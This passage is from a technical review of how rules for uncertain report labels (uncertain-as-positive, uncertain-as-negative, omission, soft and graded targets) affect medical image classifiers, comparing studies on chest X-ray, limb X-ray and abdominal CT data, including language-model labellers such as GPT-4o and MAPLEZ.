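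They report results 2–3% better than CheXpert's for cardiomegaly, consolidation and edema, and argue that random flipping avoids the drawbacks of the other rules. But they compared their classifiers with the published CheXpert scores instead of training one under each rule themselves. They also trained for longer, on five findings instead of 14, with different image processing and separate networks for front and side views. Any of these differences could account for the improvement.

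### Larger and different test sets

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared the rules on other patients in *Learning Image Labels On-the-Fly for Training Robust Classification Models*. The Boston dataset includes labels from both the NegBio and the CheXpert labeller. They made four versions of the training labels by setting each labeller's uncertain labels to 1 or 0, and trained the same network on each version. They tested the classifiers on Boston images with automated labels and on 3,643 hand-labelled front-view X-rays from OpenI, an Indiana University collection. The table shows the mean AUC over 14 findings.

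| Training labels | Boston test images | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| NegBio, uncertain-as-positive | 0.825 | 0.751 |
| NegBio, uncertain-as-negative | 0.821 | 0.756 |
| CheXpert, uncertain-as-positive | 0.824 | 0.755 |
| CheXpert, uncertain-as-negative | 0.810 | 0.752 |

On the Indiana images, all four classifiers are within 0.005 of one another. Uncertain-as-negative is slightly better with NegBio's labels and slightly worse with CheXpert's, so neither rule has a consistent advantage. The largest difference, 0.014 between the two CheXpert versions, appears on the Boston images, where the reference labels are also automated.

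The rule affected the accuracy of the training labels much more than the classifiers' average performance, which hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had a trained member of staff label 1,000 Boston reports by hand and scored the four sets of automated labels against the manual ones. The mean AUC was about 0.87 when uncertain labels were counted as positive and 0.81 when they were counted as negative. For pneumonia, the CheXpert labels scored 0.955 and 0.694 respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that such networks are not very sensitive to changes in the labels and can partly overcome label noise.

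The hand labels also complicate the CheXpert explanation for consolidation. Counting hedged consolidation as positive matched them better (0.875 against 0.777), whereas the Stanford radiologists had often judged such cases negative. This is probably because the Boston labels came from the report text, while the Stanford panel looked at the images. Wang and colleagues explain that their annotators tended to mark a disease as present when the radiologist had seen something abnormal but was unsure which disease it was.

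Choosing a different labeller can improve the labels more than choosing a different rule. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) converted the CheXpert and CheXbert labels in both ways and compared each result with the radiologists' image labels in the CheXpert test set. None of the four combinations had a weighted F1 above 0.55, while VisualCheXbert, the labeller designed to match the images, reached 0.73.

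*Uncertainty‐suppressed long‐tailed learning* (Li, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. Li split the CheXpert patients into new training, validation and test groups, with 20% (roughly 13,000 people) in the test group. The mean AUC covers all 14 observations.

| Rule | Mean AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.842 | 0.834–0.849 |
| Uncertain-as-negative | 0.846 | 0.838–0.853 |
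| Uncertain-as-positive | 0.850 | 0.842–0.857 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.845–0.860 |

These intervals are far narrower than those for 200 patients, and the rules still differ by only 0.011. The gap between omission and the soft label probably exceeds sampling error, since their intervals barely overlap even without accounting for both classifiers having scored the same patients. The gap of 0.004 between uncertain-as-positive and uncertain-as-negative is too small to show which rule is better. The intervals account for chance in which patients were in the test group, but not for chance variation between training runs.

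Li's own method reached 0.864. Many methods for unbalanced data give extra weight to rare findings, and Li reduces that weight when the label is uncertain, so that a rare finding with many hedges does not dominate training. The method also adjusts the image features separately for each finding, so the gain does not come from the treatment of uncertain labels alone. In Li's test, reducing the weight did not significantly improve average F1 over the plain soft label.

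Soft labels outperformed omission in three studies, by 0.014 in Barbano's, 0.008 to 0.011 in Pham's and 0.011 in Li's. No one study is conclusive, but their agreement makes a small real advantage likely. One explanation is that omission discards images a network could still learn from. An advantage of 0.01 is still smaller than the improvement from a better network.

The labels in Li's test group come from reports, which is a disadvantage compared with the old validation set. A classifier can score well on these labels by predicting what Stanford's radiologists would write, even where a panel looking at the image would disagree.

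### When the test labels follow the rule

If a test set's labels come from reports, some of them are uncertain too, and the researcher has to convert those as well. This can change the test more than the classifier. In *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, the same test examinations have different numbers of positive cases under the two rules:

| Finding | Positive if uncertain counts as positive | Positive if uncertain counts as negative |
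|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 144 | 88 |
| Cardiomegaly | 133 | 99 |
| Pleural effusion | 66 | 60 |
| Edema | 45 | 20 |
| Consolidation | 36 | 30 |

Labelling uncertain cases as negative instead of positive removes more than half of the positive edema cases. If each classifier is tested on labels made with its own rule, one has to detect possible or definite edema and the other only definite edema. The second task may be easier, because definite cases are probably more obvious in the image. A fair comparison uses the same test labels for both classifiers and varies only the training labels.

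Published scores do not always allow a comparison of these rules. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* counts uncertain labels as negative in both training and testing. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* omits uncertain labels and tests on the official validation images, which have only yes-or-no labels.

Aich Roy and Bhattacharya (2026) object in *AdURA-Net* that such yes-or-no labels hide the uncertain cases. They set aside 7,642 images from the CheXpert training data for testing and kept the uncertain labels. This tests whether a classifier can recognise the images about which radiologists hedge. Because the uncertain labels don't record whether the finding was present, the test can't be used to determine which rule leads to better diagnoses.

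### Mild and severe cases

Most of these studies measure how well a classifier separates patients who have a finding from those who don't. Peng and colleagues, who devised the reduced penalty for uncertain cases that look negative, instead tested whether a classifier gives severe cases higher scores than mild ones. They used the Boston images and tested only patients with a definite positive label. They counted a case as typical if, for example, the report called the finding severe or worsening, and as atypical if it called the finding mild or improving. The AUC here is the chance that a typical case scores above an atypical one. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three training runs.

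| Rule | Consolidation | Edema |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.748 ± 0.010 | 0.637 ± 0.009 |
| Uncertain-as-negative | 0.768 ± 0.006 | 0.557 ± 0.001 |
| Uncertain-as-positive | 0.772 ± 0.014 | 0.637 ± 0.012 |
| Reduced penalty | 0.804 ± 0.008 | 0.666 ± 0.009 |

For edema, the uncertain-as-negative rule scores 0.08 lower than the other two standard rules. This is the largest effect of any rule in these experiments and far greater than the variation between training runs. However, the standard deviations do not reflect the choice of patients, and the official validation set has only about 240 reports with a positive edema label. Peng and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint on the same data. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

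The direction of the effect for edema is surprising, because if radiologists mostly hedge about mild edema, counting those cases as negative should lower the scores of mild cases and make severe ones stand out more. Peng and colleagues suggest that hedged edema is often closer to a positive finding, as in "likely superimposed pulmonary edema". If so, training the classifier to call such images negative would also lower the scores of some severe cases. For consolidation, the two hard rules performed equally well, and both did better than omission, so the effect again depends on the finding.

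The reduced penalty did best for both findings. Peng and colleagues also applied it to the definite labels, which explains part of its advantage. With the uncertain cases left out, it raised the AUC from 0.748 to 0.773 for consolidation and from 0.637 to 0.643 for edema. The rest of the advantage came from including the uncertain cases.

### Calibration

There is little direct evidence on how the rules affect calibration. Irvin and colleagues report a scaled Brier score of 0.110 for their final model, and 0.101 after Platt scaling, but that model combined three rules. Pham and colleagues and Mitra and colleagues compare the rules by AUC, and Li adds F1 and a measure based on precision and recall. None of these metrics measures calibration.

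The closest evidence comes from a classifier that reads reports instead of images. In *Hesitation is defeat*, Manzo and Ive (2025) trained the language model BERT to decide whether a Boston report describes edema. They changed the uncertain labels to positive, to negative, or randomly to either. In cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, accuracy was 98% when uncertain labels became positive, 97% when they became negative and 89% when they were assigned at random.

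These accuracies are weak evidence of which rule is better, because Manzo and Ive scored each classifier against labels converted by its own rule. About 20% of the labels were uncertain. After random conversion, even a perfect reader would match only half of those on average, which limits overall accuracy to about 90%. The classifier trained on random labels was already close to that limit.

The more useful result is that the choice of rule changed how confident the classifiers were about hedged reports. Manzo and Ive measured each prediction's entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5 and lowest near 0 or 1. The correlation between high entropy and an uncertain label was about 0.85 with random labels, and 0.11 or less with either of the other rules. The classifier trained on random labels was therefore less confident about hedged reports than about plain statements, while the other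 two were usually as confident about both. This is as expected from the algebra, because if every report with "possible edema" has the label 1, a classifier that recognises the phrase learns a probability near 1, however many of those patients have edema.

An image classifier does not receive the report's wording, so it gives hedged and definite cases the same probability if their images look alike. The distortion from the labelling rule should therefore be weaker and spread over more patients. Measuring it would require comparing the probabilities predicted under each rule with a panel's labels for the same images. The 500 examinations in the CheXpert test set would allow this comparison.

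## Does the rule matter when a language model writes the labels?

Most of the chest X-ray comparisons used labels from hand-written rules, which miss many hedges. A language model might produce better uncertain labels, and the rule for handling them might then matter more. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this using GPT-4o labels for X-rays of collarbones, elbows and thumbs, and found no significant difference between counting uncertain labels as positive and counting them as negative. But GPT-4o marked fewer than 1% of the labels uncertain, so the two sets of training labels were nearly identical. *GreenRFM* found larger differences on CT scans, but its uncertain code also covers findings the report doesn't mention.

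### From German reports to labels

The X-rays came from adults examined at University Hospital Aachen between 2010 and 2024, and covered 1,170 collarbones, 3,755 elbows and 1,978 thumbs. Kreutzer and colleagues left out follow-up examinations and patients who had had surgery. These exclusions probably removed many reports that call a finding "unchanged", which the CheXpert labeller would count as uncertain.

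GPT-4o filled in a template for each report, with 26 findings for the collarbone, 29 for the elbow and 25 for the thumb. The prompt allowed "true" only for a finding that the radiologist confirmed without hedging. It listed German hedging phrases that should lead to "uncertain", including the equivalents of "most likely", "suspected" and "cannot be ruled out". The prompt required "false" for a finding that the radiologist denied or did not mention, so no label was meant to be blank.

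The prompt also required consistent labels for specific and general findings, but GPT-4o's labels were not always consistent. The radial head is the upper end of the radius, one of the two forearm bones, so every radial head fracture is also a radius fracture. Yet the training set has 312 definite radial head fractures and only 218 definite radius fractures. At least 94 examinations are therefore missing a "true" label for radius fracture. Switching between the two rules changes only 54 labels for that finding, so this error affects more cases than the choice of rule does.

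A medical student supervised by a senior radiologist corrected GPT-4o's labels for the test sets against the reports. When a report hedged, they used follow-up images to decide whether the finding was present. Both classifiers were therefore tested against the same definite labels, so the test did not change with the rule. A second test set of 300 examinations per region came from University Hospital Cologne.

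### How many hedges GPT-4o found

GPT-4o got 98.6% of the 61,488 test labels right, although always answering "false" would probably have scored about 95%. GPT-4o filled in the whole template correctly for 71–86% of reports, depending on the region and hospital.

GPT-4o did much worse on hedged findings. The table compares the number of reports in which the human checkers found an uncertain label with the number that GPT-4o detected.

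| Region | Aachen, by hand | Aachen, GPT-4o | Cologne, by hand | Cologne, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 9 of 233 | 2 | 16 of 300 | 10 |
| Elbow | 78 of 745 | 48 | 49 of 300 | 26 |
| Thumb | 38 of 393 | 21 | 48 of 300 | 40 |

In total, GPT-4o detected 147 of 238 hedged reports (62%), even though the prompt listed typical phrases. These counts do not show how often it marked a plain statement as uncertain.

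Even the human checkers found fewer hedges than Kreutzer and colleagues had expected from American studies. The researchers suggest that American radiologists may hedge more because they fear lawsuits more. The body part examined could also explain some of the difference, since hedges about fractures are rare in the CheXpert data as well.

### Two classifiers for each region

For each region, Kreutzer and colleagues trained one classifier under the uncertain-as-positive rule and one under the uncertain-as-negative rule. Both used ResNet50, a common 50-layer image network, with the same settings. The table gives the mean AUC over all findings with at least ten positive cases in both test sets. The Cologne means for the collarbone and thumb are calculated from the scores for individual findings.

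| Region | Aachen, as positive | Aachen, as negative | Cologne, as positive | Cologne, as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Elbow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Thumb | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The difference between the rules was not significant for any single finding either. The lowest p-value, after correction for the number of tests, was 0.41, for radius fractures in Cologne (0.84 with uncertain labels counted as positive, 0.88 with them counted as negative).

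Sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of patients without the finding whom the classifier correctly clears) differed much more. For thumb fractures in Aachen, treating uncertain labels as positive gave 51% sensitivity and 83% specificity, while treating them as negative gave 66% and 63%. Both measures depend on a threshold, which Kreutzer and colleagues set separately for each classifier by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation images.

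However, the rule may not have caused these shifts. For collarbone fractures, both rules produced the same training and validation labels, with 379 positive training examinations and 95 positive validation examinations. The two classifiers still differed in sensitivity (80% and 91%) and specificity (94% and 81%) in Aachen. Chance differences in training and in the choice of threshold can evidently produce large shifts on their own.

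The AUCs also vary a good deal by chance. The largest gap between the rules, 0.59 against 0.70, was for swelling or bruising around the collarbone. For that finding, the choice of rule changed only one training label, and the Aachen test set had 12 positive cases.

### How many labels could the rule change?

A rule can affect only the labels that GPT-4o marked uncertain. There were few of these in the training and validation sets, as the label counts show.

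| Region | True | Uncertain | False | Uncertain, share of all labels | Rise in positives if uncertain becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 1,942 | 42 | 22,378 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Elbow | 2,958 | 492 | 83,811 | 0.6% | 17% |
| Thumb | 1,529 | 231 | 37,865 | 0.6% | 15% |

The rise in positives is a better measure of the rule's importance than the share of all labels it affects, because most labels are "false" for findings that nobody suspected. At the elbow and thumb, about one positive label in seven depended on the rule. At the collarbone, the two classifiers had practically the same training data, so we can learn almost nothing about the rule by comparing them.

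In the CheXpert data, the same switch raises the number of positives by 12% for pleural effusion, 24% for edema and 100% for atelectasis. Only atelectasis showed a clear difference in AUC between the two rules. The differences for pleural effusion and edema were about 0.01 or less. If limb X-rays behave similarly, the difference at the elbow and thumb should be around 0.01, which this study was much too small to detect.

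The rule changed more labels for some fractures. The next table lists every finding that has a published AUC and gained at least a fifth more positive training examples under the rule.

| Finding | Positives in training, as negative → as positive | Aachen AUC, as positive / as negative | Cologne AUC, as positive / as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any elbow fracture | 379 → 505 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
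| Radius fracture | 218 → 272 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Radial head fracture | 312 → 388 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| Any thumb fracture | 197 → 269 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| Fracture of the thumb's end bone | 128 → 163 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Fracture of the bone below it | 50 → 75 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| Partial dislocation at the base of the thumb | 18 → 24 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.61 |

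The uncertain-as-negative rule is ahead in 10 of these 14 comparisons and behind in 3, with an average lead of 0.016. This might be a small real effect, but the comparisons are not independent. A radial head fracture also counts as a radius fracture and an elbow fracture, and each region has only one pair of classifiers. The widest gap, 0.46 against 0.53, is between two classifiers that did no better than guessing.

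The counts also allow a rough estimate of how many hedged fractures were real. Among thumb examinations in the training set, 15.5% have a fracture if uncertain labels count as negative and 21.2% if they count as positive. In the hand-corrected Aachen test set, the figure is 18.6%, about halfway between. The training and test sets were split to keep the mix of labels similar, so perhaps half of the hedged thumb fractures were real. If so, the two rules would mislabel about the same number of them.

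The corresponding figures for the elbow are 15.7%, 21.0% and 21.7%, which suggests that most hedged elbow fractures were real. This estimate is less reliable, though, because the human checkers also added definite fractures that GPT-4o had missed.

### How large an effect could the study have missed?

For elbow fractures in Aachen, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.83–0.90 when uncertain labels were treated as positive and 0.85–0.91 when they were treated as negative. Both classifiers were tested on the same patients, so the errors in the two AUCs are correlated. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the difference of 0.01 between the AUCs has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. For thumb fractures, which had 73 positive cases compared with 162 for elbow fractures, the margin is about 0.07.

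An effect as large as CheXpert's 0.047 for atelectasis is therefore unlikely for elbow fractures but quite possible for thumb fractures. An effect of 0.01 or 0.02 could have gone unnoticed in either region.

When GPT-4o missed a hedge, it labelled the finding true or false, and both classifiers trained on that same label, which made them more alike. GPT-4o detected 48 of the 78 hedged reports in the Aachen elbow data. If it missed hedges at the same rate in the training data, perfect detection would have produced roughly 800 uncertain labels instead of 492. That is still less than 1% of all labels, but considerably more positives would have depended on the rule.

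Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found no significant difference because of limited statistical power. The elbow results support their conclusion that their classifiers tolerate a modest amount of uncertainty in the labels. The thumb results are too imprecise to support the stronger claim in their abstract, that uncertainty "did not influence the performance of these models". The researchers did not test omission or soft labels, and they had too few hedges to separate "probable" from "less likely".

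### When the uncertain code covers most labels

Other researchers have trained CT classifiers on labels from language models. *LEAVS* (2025) adapts the MAPLEZ prompts to abdominal CT reports and describes its classification results as preliminary. *GreenRFM* compares rules directly, using the Merlin collection of abdominal CT scans and labels from Doubao, a ByteDance language model.

The GreenRFM prompt lists 30 findings and has Doubao use the code −1 if a report is "ambiguous, uncertain, or lacks information". When the same prompt was applied to reports from a hospital in Anhui, China, an average of 59% of the labels for each finding were −1, roughly a hundred times the share in the German elbow and thumb data. Any rule for handling these −1 labels applies mostly to findings that the reports don't mention.

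The GreenRFM team trained the image network under five rules. The table includes the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the finding was present. The last column gives the specificity when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of true cases.

| Rule for the −1 labels | AUC | Calibration error | Specificity at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
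| Target of 0 with weight 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.160 | 0.527 |
| Two ordered outputs | 0.866 | 0.172 | 0.516 |
| Omission | 0.863 | 0.155 | 0.513 |
| Separate class | 0.862 | 0.166 | 0.522 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0.860 | 0.161 | 0.455 |

The AUCs are within 0.011 of one another, and their confidence intervals all overlap. Calibration also hardly differs, although it is poor under every rule. The soft label is clearly worse only in the last column. At a threshold that catches 95% of cases, a classifier trained with it would correctly clear 45.5% of patients without the finding, compared with 51–53% under the other rules.

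Soft labels did better than omission on chest X-rays. They may do worse here because 0.5 is too high a target for findings that are mostly unmentioned.

None of these five rules simply turns every −1 into a 1 or a 0 at full weight. The GreenRFM team tried that in a separate test of how much label noise the network could tolerate:

| Treatment of the −1 labels | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
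| Omission | 0.856 | 0.846–0.866 |
| All changed to negative | 0.828 | 0.818–0.840 |
| All changed to positive | 0.785 | 0.772–0.799 |
| Each changed to one or the other at random | 0.770 | 0.758–0.784 |

The choice matters here, since counting the labels as positive lowers the AUC by 0.071, more than the gap for atelectasis in CheXpert. The label counts from the Anhui hospital help explain why. Only 39 of its reports are positive for appendicitis, while 6,379 have the code −1. If every −1 became positive, 99% of the positive examples would come from reports that hedged about appendicitis or, more often, did not discuss it.

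Random assignment, which changes each uncertain label to 1 or 0 with equal probability, scored 0.770, while a soft label of 0.5 scored 0.860. In theory, the two should teach a classifier the same thing. The scores come from different experiments, but omission scored almost the same in both, so the gap is probably real. A likely explanation is that a network with limited data partly memorises the random labels, whereas a constant 0.5 gives it no false labels to memorise. This is a reason to doubt the random flipping that Agarwal and Sinha used on chest X-rays.

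The differences shrank after a second stage of training, in which the network learned to match scans with written reports. The AUC was then 0.835 with the uncertain labels omitted, 0.825 with them treated as negative and 0.797 with them treated as positive.

### Rules inside the prompt

A language model can also apply a rule for hedges while labelling. The GreenRFM team had a radiologist check 565 of Doubao's labels, chosen to include plenty of difficult wording. Doubao had marked 157 of them −1, but the radiologist considered only 39 of those uncertain and judged the finding present in 82. In one type of case, the report described a kidney cyst, but Doubao did not infer a dark area in the kidney on the scan. GPT-4o, by contrast, used "uncertain" too rarely on the German reports.

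A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the radiologist on 78% of the labels, compared with 72% for Doubao. Adding six instructions to the prompt raised Claude's agreement to 92%. Agreement would probably be lower on new reports, because the team wrote the instructions after studying Doubao's errors on the same 565 labels. One instruction was to mark hedged findings as present, which applies the uncertain-as-positive rule before training. Another kept −1 for findings that the report omits. The team did not retrain its classifiers on the new labels, so the effect on classifier accuracy is unknown.

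When a prompt allows only two answers, the language model decides how to label hedged findings. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, GPT-4o labelled 2,097 chest X-ray examinations from Boston as diseased or not diseased, with 68.8% labelled diseased. Four image networks were then trained on these labels. A developer would have to label the reports again to compare the two rules.

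## Do graded probabilities work better than one uncertain label?

A radiologist who writes "likely pneumonia" is more confident than one who writes "pneumonia cannot be excluded", but a single uncertain label gives both reports the same training target. Graded methods give each phrase its own target, such as 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

Classifiers trained on graded targets have scored slightly higher on average than those trained on hard labels of 1 or 0, with AUC gains below 0.01. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the grading, because the experiments with published figures compare graded targets with hard labels, and a single soft label of 0.5 can also beat those.

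### Turning a phrase into a number

The simplest method is a table that converts the wording of a report into probabilities. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Expert Uncertainty and Severity Aware Chest X-Ray Classification by Multi-Relationship Graph Learning*, made one with radiologists for the Boston reports. It assigns 0.7 to "probable", "likely", "may" and "could", 0.5 to "might" and "possible", and 0.3 to phrases such as "not exclude". A denied finding gets 0 and an unmentioned one gets 0.1, which seems sensible because leaving a finding out is weaker evidence of its absence than denying it.

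In a table that assigns a probability to each hedging term, the entries for the most common terms matter far more than the rest. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) counts 155,542 uses of 35 hedging terms in the Boston reports, and "likely", "may" and "appears" make up 49% of them. The table's value of 0.7 for "may" is also one of the more doubtful, because many of the doctors in Gunn and colleagues' survey gave "may represent" a probability of 25% or less.

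Radiologists can also choose a grade themselves while looking at an image, as they did for REFLACX, a set of chest X-rays from the Boston collection. The grades they chose from match the Memorial Sloan Kettering scale. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues later converted each grade to a range to compare it with percentages taken from reports.

| REFLACX grade | Stated probability | Range used for comparison |
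|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | over 90% | 85–100% |
| Suspicious for, probably | 75% | 60–90% |
| Possibly | 50% | 35–65% |
| Less likely | 25% | 10–40% |
| Unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% |
| Absent | none given | 0–5% |

A table that converts each hedging phrase to a probability ignores the rest of the sentence. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* gives the example of "probably pneumonia given patient history", which conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia" alone. The paper therefore uses language models to compare whole sentences, two at a time, and place 2,066 hedged findings on a scale from 0 to 1.

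The MAPLEZ labeller uses a language model to estimate how likely another radiologist would be to see the finding, so its percentages predict agreement between radiologists rather than the presence of disease. The prompt tells the model to prefer non-round numbers and to take into account that radiologists may skip low-priority findings.

An older approach trains a network to estimate how uncertain each label is. Olatunji and Yao (2019), in *Learning to estimate label uncertainty for automatic radiology report parsing*, used a recurrent network, which processes a report word by word, to add uncertainty estimates to the 0s and 1s of a rule-based labeller. Their X-ray reports covered all parts of the body. They argued that hard 0/1 targets force an image classifier to make very confident predictions even when the label is unreliable. Such estimates probably mix the radiologist's uncertainty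 about the patient with the network's uncertainty about the text.

### How accurate are the numbers?

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared MAPLEZ's percentages with the REFLACX grades for 506 images. They also tested Medical-Diff-VQA, a rule-based labeller from Zhang and Hu's group, by converting its phrases to percentages with a table much like the one above. An estimate seems to count as correct if it falls within the grade's range, so 70% for a "possibly" image would be 5 points off. The results table gives the average error in percentage points.

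| Finding | Rule-based labeller | MAPLEZ |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| Consolidation | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| Edema | 23.8 | 18.0 |
| Lung opacity | 29.9 | 24.9 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Weighted average | 25.2 | 21.9 |

The weighted average gives more weight to findings whose scores are more precise. MAPLEZ's lead of 3.3 points is significant overall, but edema and lung opacity are the only individual findings where it is significant. The conversion table may account for some of this lead, because it sets "unlikely" at 30%, while the REFLACX range for that word stops at 15%. Even if both radiologists chose the same word, the rule-based labeller would be 15 points off.

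An error of 22 points is nearly a whole step on the REFLACX scale, but radiologists also differ from one another by about that much. Five radiologists graded each of another 109 images. A single radiologist's grade was on average 20.2 points from the mean of three colleagues' grades, compared with 14.2 for MAPLEZ. MAPLEZ had a report by another radiologist, who may have known the patient's history and seen earlier images, so this doesn't mean that a language model judges X-rays better than a radiologist.

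These errors also cover findings that the report states without hedging. If a report rules out edema but the REFLACX radiologist thinks edema is probable, the estimate is far off even though the labeller read the report correctly. The figures therefore do not isolate how well MAPLEZ interprets hedges.

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked the certainty phrases in chest X-ray reports against CT, a more detailed scan. They paired 2,662 X-ray reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston with reports on matching CT scans and treated the CT reports as the truth. A language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted the findings and certainty phrases from both. They gave each phrase a spread of probabilities, rather than a single number, based on a survey of radiologists. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve that peaks at 50% and falls on both sides.

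Findings were generally present more often than weak phrases such as "possibly" implied, and less often than strong ones such as "likely" implied. If this holds elsewhere, the right target probabilities for these phrases are closer together than radiologists' interpretations suggest.

The errors also varied by finding and radiologist. Radiologists tended to understate atelectasis and overstate infection. For edema, the method of Wang, Lam and colleagues would change some uses of "present" and "likely" to "may". A table that gives "likely" the same value for every finding would therefore tend to set the target too high for edema. But part of this apparent overstatement could reflect real changes in the patients, since edema can clear between an X-ray and a CT scan.

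There is less evidence for other kinds of scan. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues ran MAPLEZ on 119 CT, MRI and PET reports and got F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.89 for the presence of findings, but they did not test its percentages on those reports. In the GreenRFM experiments on abdominal CT, a classifier with two ordered outputs did about as well as one trained under the omission rule, although most of the uncertain codes in those experiments probably came from unmentioned findings.

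### What can a classifier learn from graded targets?

If every uncertain label gets the same soft target *s*, the classifier learns to predict a probability of *a* + *su* for a group of similar images, where *a* is the share labelled true and *u* is the share labelled uncertain. With graded targets, which depend on the wording of each hedged report, it learns *a* + *mu* instead, where *m* is the mean target of the hedged reports in that group. Grading can therefore change how the classifier ranks images only if *m* differs between groups, which requires radiologists to use stronger phrases for some appearances than for others.

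Two appearances can both have 30% true, 30% false and 40% uncertain labels, but actual probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. A single soft label for all uncertain cases cannot separate them. If radiologists describe the uncertain cases as "cannot exclude" (0.3) for the first appearance and "likely" (0.7) for the second, the classifier learns 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 and 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58, which puts the two in the right order.

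Inconsistent wording weakens this effect but may not eliminate it. If a quarter of the radiologists used the opposite phrase in each case, the predictions would be 0.46 and 0.54, still in the right order. If the choice of phrase depended only on each radiologist's habits, both would be 0.50, the same as with a soft label of 0.5. Random disagreement about phrases therefore does little harm when there is plenty of data. A systematic error, such as too high a value for "likely edema", would mainly distort the predicted probabilities rather than the AUC, because each finding has its own output and its AUC depends only on patients' scores for that finding.

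The mix of phrases differs greatly between findings. The next table is calculated from Zhang, Hu and colleagues' counts for front-view X-rays in the Boston data.

| Finding | Hedged labels | Target 0.7 | Target 0.5 | Target 0.3 | Mean target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 4,238 | 83% | 4% | 13% | 0.64 |
| Edema | 550 | 74% | 11% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Pleural effusion | 1,636 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 0.60 |
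| Pneumonia | 3,871 | 57% | 6% | 36% | 0.54 |
| Consolidation | 701 | 38% | 8% | 53% | 0.47 |

Radiologists in Boston hedge about atelectasis mostly with words such as "likely" and "may", and about consolidation more often with phrases such as "cannot exclude". If radiologists at Stanford do the same, that helps explain why treating uncertain labels as positive worked well for atelectasis but badly for consolidation in the CheXpert comparison.

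A simpler alternative may be to give each finding its own fixed soft label. For atelectasis, a constant target of 0.64 would be close to the graded target in most hedged reports. Grading could help more with pneumonia, where strong and weak hedges are both common.

### Do the classifiers improve?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained the same networks on graded targets and on hard labels that counted uncertain findings as negative. With graded targets, the mean AUC rose from 0.8313 to 0.8346 for ResNet-50 and from 0.8527 to 0.8609 for their own network, which links regions of the chest in a graph. They give no confidence intervals. Switching from ResNet-50 to their own network while keeping the hard labels gave a larger increase, of 0.021.

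These gains of 0.003 and 0.008 are similar to the 0.007 gain from a soft label of 0.5 over the same rule in Li's CheXpert comparison. Grading may therefore have added nothing beyond the benefit of a softer target. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested only on images without uncertain labels, so they could have missed an improvement in uncertain cases, where grading should help most.

In a more detailed experiment, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained image classifiers on the Boston data with labels from four labellers and tested them on images that radiologists had labelled directly. They then ran an ablation study, changing parts of the MAPLEZ method to see how much each contributed. The macro AUC is a plain average over findings, while the weighted AUC again gives more weight to the more precise results.

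| Training labels | Weighted AUC | Macro AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeller | 0.899 | 0.853 |
| Medical-Diff-VQA | 0.905 | 0.858 |
| CheXbert | 0.912 | 0.861 |
| MAPLEZ, complete | 0.923 | 0.876 |
| MAPLEZ, categories instead of probabilities | 0.919 | 0.874 |
| MAPLEZ, "stable" set to 50% instead of left out | 0.918 | 0.873 |
| MAPLEZ, without training on locations | 0.916 | 0.872 |
| MAPLEZ, without synonyms in the prompts | 0.918 | 0.877 |
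| MAPLEZ, all four changes, "stable" set to present | 0.915 | 0.863 |

Using probabilities instead of categories raised the weighted AUC by 0.004, which was significant, and the macro AUC by 0.002, which was not. In the categorical labels, "uncertain" presumably counted as present, as it did when Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tested the labellers. If so, this result too comes from a comparison with a hard rule, and a single soft label for all uncertain findings might have worked just as well.

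Leaving out the "stable" cases had a slightly larger effect, 0.005 on the weighted AUC and 0.003 on the macro AUC, both significant. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues attribute this to noise in these labels.

Much of MAPLEZ's advantage does not come from graded targets. After all four changes, its labels still gave a weighted AUC 0.016 higher than the CheXpert labeller's and 0.003 higher than CheXbert's. This is consistent with *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, in which classifiers trained on VisualCheXbert labels outperformed those trained on CheXpert or CheXbert labels.

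The contributions of the four parts can't be added together. Changing them one at a time lowers the weighted AUC by 0.004, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.005, a total of 0.021, but changing all four lowers it by only 0.008. The parts may partly substitute for one another, or some of the differences may be chance variation in training.

The results for single findings make chance or indirect effects look more likely. The next table includes the share of training labels that each choice could affect most, calculated from the published label counts. "Middling" labels have a probability between 10% and 90%.

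| Finding | Complete | Categories | "Stable" at 50% | Middling labels | "Stable" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.862 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 15% | 0.5% |
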